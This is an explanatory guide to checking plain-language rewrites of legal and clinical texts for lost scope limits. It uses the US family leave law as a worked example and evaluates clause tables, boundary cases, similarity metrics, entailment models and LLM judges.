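Most published comparisons of commercial tools come from companies that sell them. Draftable's *Can AI Replace Legal Document Comparison Tools?* describes a test in which ChatGPT reported 11, 75 or 95 changes in a document, depending on the prompt, while a dedicated comparison program reported 143. These counts don't measure accuracy, and a program that marks every moved comma will score well. Litera's *Benchmark Report* compares the company's own product with newer models, including Claude 4.5 Opus and ChatGPT 5.2.

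Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* independently tested four legal AI tools on seven tasks, including redlining. The lawyers in the control group did better at redlining than the tools, according to Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers*. But the redlining task involved editing contracts, so the result doesn't show how well a tool finds the differences between two finished texts.

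### Comparing only the words that set scope

A narrower comparison covers only the wording that usually sets scope. A short program or a person with a highlighter can do the first four steps.

1. Extract every item of these kinds from both texts:
   - quantifiers and amounts, such as "all", "every", "any", "each", "most", "no", "total" and "up to";
   - words that introduce conditions and exceptions, such as "only", "if", "unless", "except" and "subject to";
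   - modal verbs and their equivalents, such as "may", "can", "must", "shall" and "be entitled to";
   - numbers, dates and durations;
   - the document's defined terms.
2. Keep each number with its unit and whatever it measures. The condensed passage contains "12 workweeks", "12-month period" and "12 months after the birth", and a bare "12" in the rewrite could match any of them.
3. Match each source item with an item of the same kind in the rewrite.
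4. List the items that vanished, appeared or changed.
5. Read each item on the list in context, and decide whether the change affects scope.

Researchers who study legislation use similar lists of phrases. In *From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) treated phrases such as "subject to" and "except where" as signs of complexity in Greek laws. They also searched 20 laws for ambiguities, finding 214 with a set of 59 word patterns and 312 with Llama 3.3. The two methods largely agreed on vague terms and on powers left to ministers. The model's extra findings were mostly circular references and contradictory clauses, which have no fixed wording. No expert had checked either set, so some of the 312 may be wrong. Still, the comparison suggests that a list of phrases can find limits with standard wording but not problems in how clauses fit together.

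Numbers are worth comparing separately. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes a system that reviews proposed changes to contracts, and reports that the system struggles with increased budgets and altered milestone dates. A program can detect a change from "30 June" to "30 July" without interpreting the contract.

Changing a modal verb can also remove an obligation. In an example from *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), a benchmark built from altered contracts, employees "shall receive" overtime pay in the original but "may receive" it at management's discretion in the altered version, which violates US labour law. In another example, a company that "will comply" with employment laws becomes one that "shall make reasonable efforts to comply". A word list that includes modal verbs would flag the harmless change from "will" to "shall" but miss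 "reasonable efforts", which weakens the promise.

### Running the comparison on the leave law

The table shows the result for the flawed rewrite. An alarm is true if the change it flags makes the rewrite cover a case that the source doesn't.

| Source | Rewrite | Alarm | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| "subject to section 2613" | – | True | An employee could ignore a request for a medical certificate |
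| "eligible employee" | – | True | Recent hires seem to qualify |
| "shall be entitled to" | "can" | False | The employee may still take leave |
| "total" | – | True | A reader could expect 12 weeks for each reason |
| "12 workweeks" | "12 weeks" | False | The length is the same for someone taking whole weeks |
| "any 12-month period" | "each year" | True | Someone who took 12 weeks in autumn could expect 12 more in January |
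| "spouse, child or parent" | – | True | Siblings and grandparents seem to count |
| "serious health condition" | – | True | A cold seems to count |
| "12 months after the birth or placement" | – | True | The parent of a two-year-old seems to qualify |

The comparison raises nine alarms, seven of them real losses. That is much easier to review than 51 marked words, and the most important loss, "eligible employee", is near the top. But the comparison caught it only because someone had put the defined terms on the list. Without them, it would have reported only four of the seven losses and missed "eligible employee".

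The faithful rewrite produces seven alarms, all of them false. A sentence about proof of illness replaced the reference to section 2613, so the reference is flagged as missing and "may" as new. "Total" became "up to", "spouse" became "husband, wife", and the deadline became a first birthday. The other two alarms are for "can" and "12 weeks", as in the flawed rewrite. An editor who rejected any rewrite with more than five alarms would reject this faithful rewrite along with the flawed one.

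A list of accepted synonyms reduces false alarms. If "entitled to" may match "can", "workweek" may match "week", and "spouse" may match "husband or wife", the flawed rewrite keeps its seven true alarms and loses both false ones. The faithful rewrite drops to four alarms. But treating "each year" as a synonym of "any 12-month period" would hide a true alarm.

### The clause table

A clause table compares meanings instead of words, so it needs a reader. The reader splits the source into the smallest pieces that each affect who gets what, when or on which condition. Each row pairs one piece with the words in the rewrite that express it. A piece may correspond to several sentences in the rewrite, or to none.

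The checker then gives each row a mark:

- Kept: the rewrite covers the same cases.
- Moved: the limit is still there, but in another place.
- Narrowed: the rewrite covers fewer cases.
- Widened: the rewrite covers more cases.
- Missing: nothing in the rewrite expresses the piece.

| Source | Flawed rewrite | Mark | Faithful rewrite | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject to section 2613 | – | Missing | "An employer may ask for proof of the illness" | Moved |
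| an eligible employee | "Employees" | Widened | "Eligible employees" | Kept |
| shall be entitled to | "can take" | Kept | "can take" | Kept |
| a total of 12 workweeks of leave | "12 weeks of leave" | Widened | "up to 12 weeks off" | Kept |
| in any 12-month period | "each year" | Widened | "in any 12-month period" | Kept |
| to care for a new child | "to care for a new child" | Kept | "for a new child" | Kept |
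| or for a spouse, child or parent | "family member" | Widened | "a husband, wife, child or parent" | Kept |
| with a serious health condition | "sick" | Widened | "with a serious health condition" | Kept |
| Leave for a new child ends 12 months after the birth or placement | – | Missing | "stops on the first birthday, or one year after placement" | Kept |

The table finds the same seven changes as the scope-word comparison, with no false alarms on the faithful rewrite. But someone has to judge every pair, including the harmless ones, and two checkers may disagree about a word like "sick".

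The mark "missing" alone doesn't show whether the scope widened or narrowed, so a checker can add "limit" or "right" next to it. Both rows marked "missing" for the flawed rewrite are limits.

One source piece may need several matches in the rewrite. For example, the seven-sentence plain-language version of the leave rule spread "an eligible employee" over three sentences. If each source piece could have only one match, two of those sentences would look like additions with no basis in the source.

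### Reading in both directions

The table above matches each clause of the source to its counterpart in the rewrite, which is the better direction for finding lost limits. But a checker who works only in that direction may miss text that the rewrite added. If the flawed rewrite had said that leave was "at full pay", no row in the table would have included those words.

In the reverse reading, the checker looks for the words in the source that support each claim in the rewrite. The claim "Employees can take leave" is broader than the source sentence, which is about eligible employees.

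*SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) reproduces, in English and German, part of a Swiss government web page about online shopping. In the English version, "any online retailer" that wants to sell radio equipment or electrical appliances to customers in Switzerland must have an intermediary there. The German version puts that duty only on foreign websites. Someone checking the English text against the German would find no basis for applying the duty to a shop in Zurich.

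An experiment on clinical notes supports listing the contents of the source first. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, removed one fact from each of 293 consultation notes. They mixed in 112 intact notes and asked models to find the faulty ones using transcripts of the consultations. The best of eight designs that judged the whole note at once flagged 8.3 percent of the faulty notes and 6.5 percent of the intact ones. When a model first listed the facts in the transcript, without seeing the note, and then checked the note for each fact, it flagged 24.6 percent of the faulty notes and 2.7 percent of the intact ones. A single prompt that told a model to do both steps flagged 36.9 percent of the faulty notes and 6.2 percent of the intact ones.

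Making a list helped, but even the best method missed nearly two thirds of the faulty notes. (The lead author's company runs such judges commercially.) A list can also be too long to be useful. A simpler method that checked about 62 facts per consultation flagged 98.7 percent of the intact notes, because real notes never contain everything discussed. For the same reason, a clause table for a leaflet should include the source's rights and limits but leave out its procedural detail.

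### How well software pairs clauses

Pairing clauses by hand is manageable for a one-page leaflet but slow for a benefits manual. *RegTrack* (Yu, Li and Ostarek, 2026) tested software on 4,772 pairs of provisions from successive versions of six EU regulations. It tested two tasks, first separately and then together: finding a provision's counterpart in the other version, and classifying the change between the two, such as a change of meaning or only of grammar. In the combined test, an answer counted as correct only if both the counterpart and the kind of change were right.

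The search ran in both directions, so provisions with no counterpart in the other version counted as deletions if they were in the old version and additions if they were in the new one. The table's pairing column gives accuracy averaged across the kinds of change. The other columns give F1 averaged across those kinds, so that rare changes count as much as common ones.

| Method | Pairing | Kind of change | Both |
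|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance (counts changed characters) | 70.0 | 55.6 | 52.5 |
| DocuToads (a text comparison that follows moved passages) | 78.1 | 54.4 | 54.8 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 (compares numerical representations of meaning) | 79.6 | 66.5 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (a large language model) | 70.8 | 91.6 | 56.8 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 was by far the best at naming a change when given the correct pair, but it was no better than edit distance at finding the pair. Its score fell from 91.6 to 56.8 when it had to do both. If an office wants a model to propose marks for a clause table, a person should therefore correct the pairing first. Automated verdicts on the pairs also contain errors.

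Buyers should ask how a seller calculated its accuracy figure. The MiniLM method had a plain accuracy of 91.9 percent but scored only 59.7 on the combined task. About three quarters of the pairs in the dataset hadn't changed, so a method could get a high accuracy score while missing many of the changes that matter.

A plain-language rewrite would probably be harder to align than these regulations, because successive versions of a law share most of their wording. Wastl and colleagues tested software on texts that differ more, 224 Swiss government pages in English and three other languages. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the correlation with human annotators' marks was 12 to 26 for the best method, depending on the language pair, and 1 to 6 for GPT-4o. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately, at 44 to 65. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored about 80 on an artificial test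 but at most 5 on the real pages, so an office should test any tool on its own documents before relying on it.

### Changes that slip through

Some changes of scope are hard to see with any of these methods.

| Change | Word diff | Scope-word comparison | Clause table |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Patients with severe asthma" becomes "patients" | Marked | No alarm unless "severe" is on the list | Widened, if the condition has its own row |
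| "Was superior" becomes "is superior" | Marked | No alarm | Easily marked as kept |
| "12 months and 1,250 hours" becomes "12 months or 1,250 hours" | Marked | No alarm | Easily marked as kept |
| An exception moves to a footnote | Marked as a deletion and an insertion | No alarm | Moved |
| A time limit stays but now applies to a different right | Depends on the word order | Usually no alarm | Visible to a careful reader |

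The diff looks best in this table only because it marks every change in wording. In a full paraphrase, those marks would be mixed in with dozens of others.

The rewrite in the asthma example creates an implicit universal by dropping "severe", so a checker who searches it for a new "all" or "every" won't find the error. The scope-word comparison has to look for the lost condition. A word list drawn up for employment law won't include "severe", so a clinical office would need to add words for severity, age groups and earlier treatments.

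Splitting the source into rows makes a change from "and" to "or" easier to miss, because the connective falls between two rows. The 12 months of service and the 1,250 hours each have a row, and both rows are marked "kept" even if the rewrite requires only one of them. Giving the connective its own row solves this. Research summaries also need a row for tense, which records when and in whom the researchers observed the result.

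When a limit is marked "moved", the checker should look again at the page layout. If a leaflet promises leave to "employees" in large type and restricts it to eligible employees in a footnote, the limit is still there, but many readers will see only the promise. Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness in their fact-by-fact checks, which failed when a note had lost the main statement of a fact but still mentioned it under another heading. The checker should record where each limit appears and whether someone who reads only the main promise would know about it.

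## Checking the rewrite against limits stated elsewhere

In the clause table, the faithful rewrite of the leave law lost nothing from its source passage, but it is still too broad. A married couple who work for the same company would read it as giving each of them 12 weeks off with a new baby, although section 2612(f) lets their employer limit them to a combined 12 weeks. A mother would read it as giving her time off to nurse her 30-year-old son after an operation, but the law covers a son aged 18 or older only if a disability makes him incapable of self-care. Neither limit is in the source passage, so comparing the rewrite with that passage could not reveal that they are missing.

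### Where the other limits are

The limit on adult children is in a definition. Other limits are in a section that the passage names after "subject to", or in a part of the document the passage doesn't mention. For example, a clinical guideline may have its recommendation, dose table and contraindications in three separate chapters.

A different document can narrow the rule too. The statute's definition of a parent doesn't mention in-laws, but the federal regulations in eCFR's *Part 825—The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993* exclude them. Later amendments can add or end rights. A higher law can also limit what someone can do about a violated right. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #28Q*, state employees may face limits on suing over leave for their own serious health conditions. The notes to section 2612 on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site, refer readers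 to a list of laws that the Supreme Court has held unconstitutional in whole or in part.

A model's output is unlikely to include a warning that such a limit exists. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) concludes that when a model misreads a term without the document's own definition, its confidence and the consistency of its answers give little sign that the definition is missing. When the researchers added a contract's definitions to questions about it, GPT-5.6-terra corrected more errors than it introduced, but about half of its original errors remained.

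### Tracing the limits

A person can build a register of limits, with the source of each one, in six steps:

1. List every defined term and cross-reference in the passage.
2. Read the text behind each one, and enter any limit in the register.
3. Add the defined terms and references in that text to the list, unless they are already on it.
4. Search the whole document for places that refer back to the passage, and treat them the same way.
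5. Look for amendments, notes, regulations and higher rules that affect anything in the register.
6. Stop when a full round adds no new limit.

The third step can require following a chain of definitions outside the passage. For example, "eligible employee" is defined in section 2611(2), which uses the word "employer". Under the definition of "employer", a private employer must also have had at least 50 employees in 20 or more weeks of the current or previous year.

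The fourth step finds limits that the passage doesn't refer to. For example, a search for "subsection (a)" finds section 2612(f), which mentions "leave under subsection (a)", and section 2612(b), under which an employee can't split leave for a new child into separate periods unless the employer agrees.

Replacing a citation with the text it cites helps, and *CRAwLeR* (2026) uses this method to write test questions for legal search systems. "An eligible employee" then becomes "an employee with at least 12 months' service and 1,250 hours". An entry that only reads "see section 2613" leaves out the limit itself. Models made a similar mistake in *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs*. One rule allowed a company to close a complaint if it had complied with certain other clauses. The models turned compliance into a condition but never connected it to the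 rules in those clauses, so nothing could satisfy the condition.

Software can draft the list of references but may miss some, so someone should reread the passage after running it. The system in *From Regulation to Requirements* (2026) was almost never wrong about the references it extracted, but it missed 36 of 232 in the GDPR and 44 of 350 in the EU AI Act. One missed reference was "paragraphs 1 and 2", which refers to paragraphs of the same article.

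### A register for the leave law

The register below is for a leaflet on leave for a new child, a sick relative or the employee's own illness. The imaginary reader works for a private company that has offices of different sizes, employs no flight crews and uses the calendar year as its leave year. Section numbers starting with 26 are from the U.S. Code on GovInfo, and those starting with 825 are from the regulations.

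| Limit | Source | Dates from | What it restricts | In the leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months with the employer | 2611(2)(A) | 1993 | All leave | State |
| 1,250 hours in the previous 12 months | 2611(2)(A) | 1993 | All leave | State |
| 50 employees within 75 miles | 2611(2)(B) | 1993 | All leave | State |
| No federal staff under title 5 | 2611(2)(B) | 1993 | All leave | Leave out |
| Separate hours test for flight crews | 2611(2)(D) | 2009 | All leave | Leave out |
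| 12 weeks in a leave year that the employer chooses | 2612(a)(1), 825.200(b) | 1993, 2013 | All leave | State the company's year |
| Ends 12 months after birth or placement | 2612(a)(2) | 1993 | New child | State |
| One continuous period unless the employer agrees | 2612(b)(1) | 1993 | New child | State |
| Married couples may have to share 12 weeks | 2612(f) | 1993 | New child, sick parent | Point to |
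| Only a spouse, parent or child; most adult children don't count | 2611(7), (12), (13) | 1993 | Sick relative | State |
| In-laws don't count as parents | 825.102 | 2013 | Sick relative | State |
| Hospital stay or continuing treatment | 2611(11), 825.113–115 | 1993, 2013 | Sick relative, own illness | Point to |
| Medical certificate if the employer asks | 2613 | 1993, amended 2008 | Sick relative, own illness | State |
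| 30 days' notice where possible | 2612(e) | 1993 | New child, planned treatment | State |

The leaflet should state a limit if it could change the answer for many readers and they have no other reason to suspect the limit exists. It can refer readers elsewhere for a limit that affects few people or takes a page to explain. It may leave out a limit that makes no difference to its readers.

A pointer to a limit stated elsewhere has to describe the people it concerns. A couple who both work for the employer will notice "If you and your husband or wife both work here, ask us about shared leave," but they can't tell from "conditions apply" that the limit concerns them.

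The column for what each limit restricts helps prevent the rewrite from applying a limit too broadly. Couples share the 12 weeks for a new child or a sick parent, but not for a sick child, so a leaflet that told them to share all their leave would be too narrow. If the company also promised employees their old jobs back, the register would need to include the conditions in section 2614(b) on highly paid staff.

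### Six boundary cases

The register lists what a rewrite should preserve, and boundary cases test whether a reader would get the right answer from the rewrite. Of the six invented people below, one has a right to leave, and each of the other five fails exactly one condition. If a reader of the rewrite would conclude that any of those five has the right, the rewrite has lost or weakened the condition that person fails.

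The person in the first case below has 11 months' service and 1,800 hours, so she has no right to leave, but only because she fails the service condition. If she had 900 hours, a rewrite that dropped the service condition would still exclude her because of her hours, and the test would not reveal the error. Her case also catches a change from "and" to "or", which is easy to miss in a clause table, because a rewrite that required 12 months *or* 1,250 hours would include her.

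The first three people in the table have newborn babies. "Unclear" means that the rewrite doesn't contain enough information for an answer.

| Person | Law | Flawed rewrite | Faithful rewrite | What the case exposes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has 11 months' service | No | Yes | Unclear | Missing length of service |
| Worked 1,200 hours in the last year | No | Yes | Unclear | Missing hours |
| Works for a firm with 45 staff within 75 miles | No | Yes | Unclear | Missing worksite test |
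| Has a healthy 13-month-old | No | Probably yes | No | Missing time limit |
| Is caring for a sister in hospital | No | Yes | No | Relatives too broad |
| Is about to start chemotherapy and can't work | Yes | No | No | Missing reason for leave |

The flawed rewrite fails all six cases. The faithful one leaves three unanswered because it keeps the word "eligible" without explaining it, and it gets the last case wrong, where an employee qualifies because of their own illness. The source passage covered only new children and sick relatives, so comparing the two texts would have given a checker no reason to look for this omission. The set needs people who do qualify, like this employee, because the other five cases can't show that a rewrite is too narrow.

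Small details can reverse these answers, as the regulations on eCFR show:

- The employee with 11 months' service can ask today for leave that starts in six weeks, because her service counts up to the day the leave begins.
- A flight attendant with 1,200 hours can qualify, because flight crews need only 504 hours and 60 percent of their guaranteed monthly total. The ordinary test applies to a baggage handler at the same airline, according to the U.S. Department of Labor.
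- The firm's staff count on the day the employee gives notice. If it has 60 people in August and 40 in December, an employee who gives notice in August keeps the right to leave in December.
- The parent of the 13-month-old qualifies if the child arrived through adoption last month, or has a serious health condition.
- The employee caring for her sister may get 26 weeks if the sister is an injured servicemember and she is the next of kin.
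- Someone with an ordinary cold usually has no right to leave, while someone starting chemotherapy does.

Each case should therefore include enough detail to have only one answer. The reversed versions are also useful as cases, especially for catching rewrites that are too strict.

It's best if one person answers from the law and another, who hasn't read it, answers from the rewrite, because someone who knows about the 1,250-hour requirement may read it into "employees" without noticing.

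The register and the cases together would lead to something like this:

> You can take up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave in a calendar year. On the first day of leave, you must have worked for us for at least 12 months, and for at least 1,250 hours in the last 12 months. We must also have at least 50 employees within 75 miles of your workplace. You can take leave for a new child until 12 months after the birth or placement. You can also take it if a serious health condition stops you from doing your job, or to care for a husband, wife, parent or child under 18 who has a serious health condition. Ask us about older children with disabilities, couples who both work here, and military families.

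This version gives the right answer in all six cases. The leaflet would still need the rest of the register, such as the rules on notice, certificates and separate periods of leave.

### Boundary cases for a medicine

The same method works for a clinical guideline. Suppose one recommends a medicine for adults with migraine. Its other chapters set a maximum dose of 20 mg a day, end treatment after 12 weeks and rule out the medicine for people with severe kidney disease. A rewrite reads, "People with migraine can take this medicine every day."

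| Limit | Just outside: the guideline says no | Just inside: the guideline says yes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A 17-year-old | Someone who turned 18 last week |
| Dose | 25 mg a day | 20 mg a day |
| Duration | A patient in week 13 | A patient in week 12 |
| Contraindication | An adult with severe kidney disease | An adult with mild kidney disease |

The rewrite doesn't exclude any of the cases in the middle column. Suppose an editor notices the last one and adds "Do not take it if you have kidney disease". The rewrite is now correct for the patient with severe disease, but the new warning is too broad, which the editor would discover only by checking the case of the patient with mild disease.

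A clinician should use the guideline to answer the cases, because limits can interact. If people with moderate kidney disease could take only 10 mg, the set would need a case that combines that dose with that illness.

### Similar structure, different answers

Boundary cases let a reviewer compare what follows from two texts instead of how the texts look. A study of Dutch law shows that these two comparisons can give very different results. Graus (2026), in *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models*, had GPT-5.1 convert parts of the Environment and Planning Act into decision models, which are sets of tables that software uses to turn a person's answers into a result, such as "permit required". The Dutch government already runs expert-built models on a public website, and Graus used 95 of them as the standard.

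He varied the input to GPT-5.1. Every run included the legal text and an example of another decision model. Some runs also included labels for who does what in the text, a list of the questions and possible results, or both. With five runs for each combination, the experiment produced 1,900 decision models.

Graus first scored each one from 0 to 1 for how closely its structure matched the official version. The list of questions and results raised the average from 0.32 to 0.43 for models that determine which rules apply to an activity, and from 0.36 to 0.55 for models that check whether an application is complete. A form with a field for each rule also helped GPT-4o in the Georgetown experiments. Both results support having a person list the conditions first.

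He then tested whether the models gave the same answers. This was practical for 58 of the 95, which he ran on 13,080 combinations of inputs. On average, the generated models matched the official result in 51 to 53 percent of combinations. Counting only the best of five runs, 19 of the 58 matched every time. (Most of the official models that decide which rules apply contained a placeholder instead of real logic, which lowered the average.)

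A generated model's structural score was a poor guide to whether it gave the official answers. Among models that scored at least 0.5, 36 percent gave the official answer less than half the time. One about wind turbine noise scored 0.85 but matched only 30 percent of the answers. In another, about alarm systems, GPT-5.1 had removed steps that did nothing, so the model scored 0.37 but still matched every answer. A plain-language rewrite can likewise give an employee the wrong answer even if it follows its source clause by clause, or the right answer even if it reorganises everything.

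The models that decide which rules apply had lower structural scores when the legal text contained more references to other laws, averaging 0.60 with up to four such references and 0.37 with nine or more. The models that check applications scored about the same either way, at 0.53 and 0.54. Graus had added the referenced text only when it was in the same act, so GPT-5.1 may not have seen the text cited from other laws. But laws with many references may be difficult for other reasons, and he didn't report how references affected the answers.

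A rewrite that loses a limit can also score highly when every combination of conditions is tested. One official model has four yes-or-no questions about a wind turbine, which give 16 combinations. The owner has to notify the authorities in only one of them, when the turbine generates electricity, has a rotor wider than 2 metres, is not in a wind farm of three or more and is not in the North Sea. A version that dropped the North Sea condition would be wrong in one combination and right in the other 15, or 94 percent. A boundary case with a turbine that is in the North Sea but meets the other three conditions would reveal the error.

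Testing boundary cases also takes far less work than testing every combination. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations, which software can run but a person can't. Testing one case just inside and one just outside each condition requires 20 cases.

### Cost, unlisted limits and old registers

None of these studies measured how long a register takes to build. The work depends on how far the references have to be followed. Graus started with 316 article references from the official decision models and added only 27 by following links within the Dutch act, so experts had already done most of the searching. Free software described in *Bundesrecht* (2026) can shorten the lookup. It takes a reference to German law, such as one to item 7 in a paragraph of the Civil Code, and returns the text of that item instead of the whole section. An office can reuse a register for every leaflet, web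 page and translation based on the same rule, but a register may not be worth building for a one-off internal summary.

Boundary cases drawn from the register can't reveal a limit missing from it. If the Kalamazoo County Road Commission had built a register without the 50-employee test, its personnel manual would have passed every case. Some cases should therefore come from other sources, such as helpline questions, past complaints and official examples.

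In a U.S. Department of Labor example, Rebekah's employer has a leave year that starts on 1 July. She has a baby on 29 April, takes eight weeks of leave by the end of June, and takes another eight from July because a new leave year has begun. A reader of the faithful rewrite, which keeps the statute's phrase "any 12-month period", would probably tell her that she had to stop after 12 weeks. The example also shows that "each year" in the flawed rewrite, which a comparison with the passage marks as widened, would be accurate for a company that uses the calendar year.

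Registers also go out of date. The list of reasons for leave in OpenJurist's *29 USC 2612* ends with the employee's own illness, so it lacks the military-family reason that Congress added in 2008. A register from 2020 would still include the public-health reason that expired that December, unless someone had removed it. Some changes appear only in notes outside the main text. Since December 2023, certain federal employees with 12 months of honourable active military service have automatically met the requirement for 12 months of employment. GovInfo has that rule in a note after the definitions, so someone who read only section 2611(2) would miss it.

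Each entry therefore needs the date of the rule and the date someone last checked it. An alert for changes to a whole volume of law would go off too often to be useful. On 20 July 2026, eCFR showed that title 29 of the federal regulations had last been amended four days earlier, but the leave law's definitions had last been amended in 2015.

A model's memory is too unreliable to use for updating the register. In *Right Number, Wrong State*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three Medicaid income limits in every US state and the District of Columbia, without letting them search. Claude gave another state's current figure for 10 of the 153 limits and GPT did so for 25, and both repeated those answers in a second run. For the limit on parents' income, both models more often gave an old figure from the right state. Claude's answer for Oklahoma, 41 percent of the federal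 poverty level, was the state's limit in 2018, so checking only that the number had once been correct would not have caught the error.

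## What similarity scores, entailment models and model judges detect

Checking a rewrite with a clause table or a set of boundary cases requires a person to read every line, so an office with hundreds of leaflets will want software to make a first pass. A similarity score measures how alike two texts are. An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from the other. A model judge is a language model instructed to decide whether the source supports a claim in the rewrite. The three respond differently when a rewrite drops the word "eligible".

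### Why similarity is the wrong test

BERTScore, one of the measures used on the SIMPLE-LAW dataset, uses an older language model called BERT to turn each word into a list of numbers that depends on the word and its neighbours. It then compares every word in the source with every word in the rewrite using cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists that point in the same direction and about 0 for two that have nothing in common. For each word, it keeps the highest score. The average of these scores over the source's words is recall (R), the average over the rewrite's words is precision (P), and the final score is F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

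Suppose "An eligible employee may take leave" becomes "An employee may take leave". The match scores in this example are invented. The five shared words each score 1, and the best match for "eligible" scores 0.6. Recall is 5.6 / 6, or 0.93, precision is 1, and F1 is 0.97. Suppose a faithful version, "Staff who qualify can have time off", has an average match of 0.8 in both directions, so its F1 is 0.8. If the pass mark is low enough for the faithful version to pass, the version that lost the condition passes too.

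The loss is even harder to see in a longer text. In the 53-word passage from the leave law, deleting "eligible" would leave F1 above 0.99 on the same assumptions. Real results fit this pattern. The revised NHS guidelines scored between 0.88 and 0.96 on BERTScore, although pharmacists found relevant changes in 18 of the 20. Laban and colleagues found only a weak link between generic similarity scores and damage to documents.

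BERTScore doesn't track lawyers' ratings well either. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025) compared several measures with lawyers' ratings of answers about contracts. BERTScore, which compared each answer with a reference answer, had a correlation of 0.16 with the correctness ratings on one set of contracts and 0.13 on another.

Scores can also change when the meaning stays the same. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) edited summaries without changing their meaning and found that scores on all six measures it tested changed to some degree.

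### A score trained on legal judgements

Developers can try to solve this problem by training a metric on human ratings, as *JUDGEBERT* does for French insurance contracts. Its dataset, FrJUDGE, has 297 short passages from standard car and home insurance forms in Quebec, each with a simplified version by GPT-4 Turbo. Five law students rated how well each version kept the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law.

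A student first chose a band: 7 to 10 for accurate, 2 to 6 for imprecise, or 1 for plainly wrong. The student then subtracted a point from the top of that band for each invented fact, omission, inconsistent term or mismatch with the source. A version that left out the maximum payout could therefore score 9 out of 10 if the student thought it otherwise accurate.

The rule about terms is lenient too. In Quebec's legal usage a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile. Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout a policy doesn't count as an inconsistency, although it could seem to extend the cover to bicycles. (A student could still record it as another kind of error.)

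The table shows each measure's correlation with the students' average scores, where 1 is perfect. For the middle column, the researchers added pairs of identical sentences and pairs of unrelated ones to the test.

| Measure | Correlation, simplifications only | Correlation, with added pairs | Simplifications scored higher than the students did |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.46 | 0.94 | 82% |
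| LENS | 0.38 | 0.56 | 30% |
| Coverage | 0.19 | 0.90 | 28% |
| MeaningBERT | 0.17 | 0.81 | 82% |
| SBERT | 0.13 | 0.92 | 77% |
| SBERT, multilingual | 0.06 | 0.90 | 78% |
| QuestEval | −0.05 | 0.68 | 28% |
| JUDGEBERT | 0.74 | – | 0% |
| JUDGEBERT, trained with added pairs | – | 0.97 | 0% |

The 0.74 is more informative than the 0.97, because the added pairs raised every other measure as well. SBERT went from 0.13 to 0.92 without getting any better at judging simplifications, since identical and unrelated sentences are easy to tell apart.

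The same pairs served as two sanity checks. A measure should score identical sentences at about 100 percent and unrelated ones at about 0. Only the version of JUDGEBERT trained on such pairs passed both checks. The version with the 0.74 correlation failed both, and BERTScore passed only the first. Neither check tests whether a measure detects a lost condition. Someone choosing a measure for rewrites would learn more by using it to compare a sentence with the same sentence without its "unless" clause.

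The students' ratings of legal meaning also agreed only slightly more than chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), so a high correlation with their average is weak evidence that JUDGEBERT measures legal meaning. JUDGEBERT never scored a simplification higher than the students did, which is surprising because a model trained to predict averages would normally score some too high and others too low. Most of the rival measures were built for English, as the researchers acknowledge, which gave JUDGEBERT an advantage.

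### What an entailment model can catch

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). When the model is used to check a rewrite, the source is the premise and each sentence of the rewrite is a hypothesis.

Entailment is much closer to the right test. The source sentence "Eligible employees may take leave" leaves open whether other employees may, so the correct label for the rewrite "Employees may take leave" is neutral. A checker that flags only contradictions would pass this rewrite, so neutral has to count as a failure too.

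The model may still get it wrong. Deleting an adjective from an everyday description is nearly always safe. For example, if a tall man is crossing the road, then a man is crossing the road. The same deletion is unsafe in a rule about everyone, and the bare plural "employees" doesn't make clear that the rule covers every employee. Changing the hypothesis to "Every employee may take leave" should make the difference clearer, although this is untested.

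Boundary cases help catch dropped time limits on permissions, because the source can entail a rewrite that omits the limit. If the hypothesis is "The parent of a healthy 13-month-old may take leave to care for the child", the model should return "entails" when the premise is a rewrite that allows the leave at any time, but not when the premise is the source. The premise also has to include the definitions, or the model will have no basis for rejecting the claim that an employee with 11 months' service is eligible.

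Testing whether the source entails the rewrite can reveal added scope but not a missing right. A leaflet that leaves out an employee's own illness may still contain only true statements. Testing the reverse, with the rewrite as premise and each source clause as hypothesis, can reveal the omission.

*FACTWASH* (2026) reports that its checker for AI rewrites detected changes to negation with an F1 of 0.91 in kinds of documents it was not tuned for. Negation depends on a small, fixed set of words. For hedges and attributions, which can be phrased in many ways, the checker found only about half the cases. Eligibility conditions also vary widely in wording, so changes to them may be similarly hard to detect.

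Even when a check finds a "not", it can be unclear what the word negates. "All patients should not stop the tablets" could mean that nobody should stop or that only some should. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), 17 percent of the test examples, mostly ones with "never", failed a check that the negation covered the whole statement. Annotators agreed unanimously on whether it did for only 77 percent of a sample of 240.

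An entailment score also needs local testing before anyone relies on it, since Williams found that such scores barely matched an annotator's.

### What changes a model judge's verdict

A model judge can read definitions, follow detailed instructions and explain its verdict, but that verdict depends heavily on the question it is given. The judge prompt in *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (2025) offers nine categories, including wrong entities, wrong circumstances and bad grammar. None is for a lost condition, so a judge that detected the missing "eligible" might put it in any of several categories. A prompt for checking rewrites should explicitly include the question: "Does this sentence cover any person, case or time that the source excludes or leaves open?"

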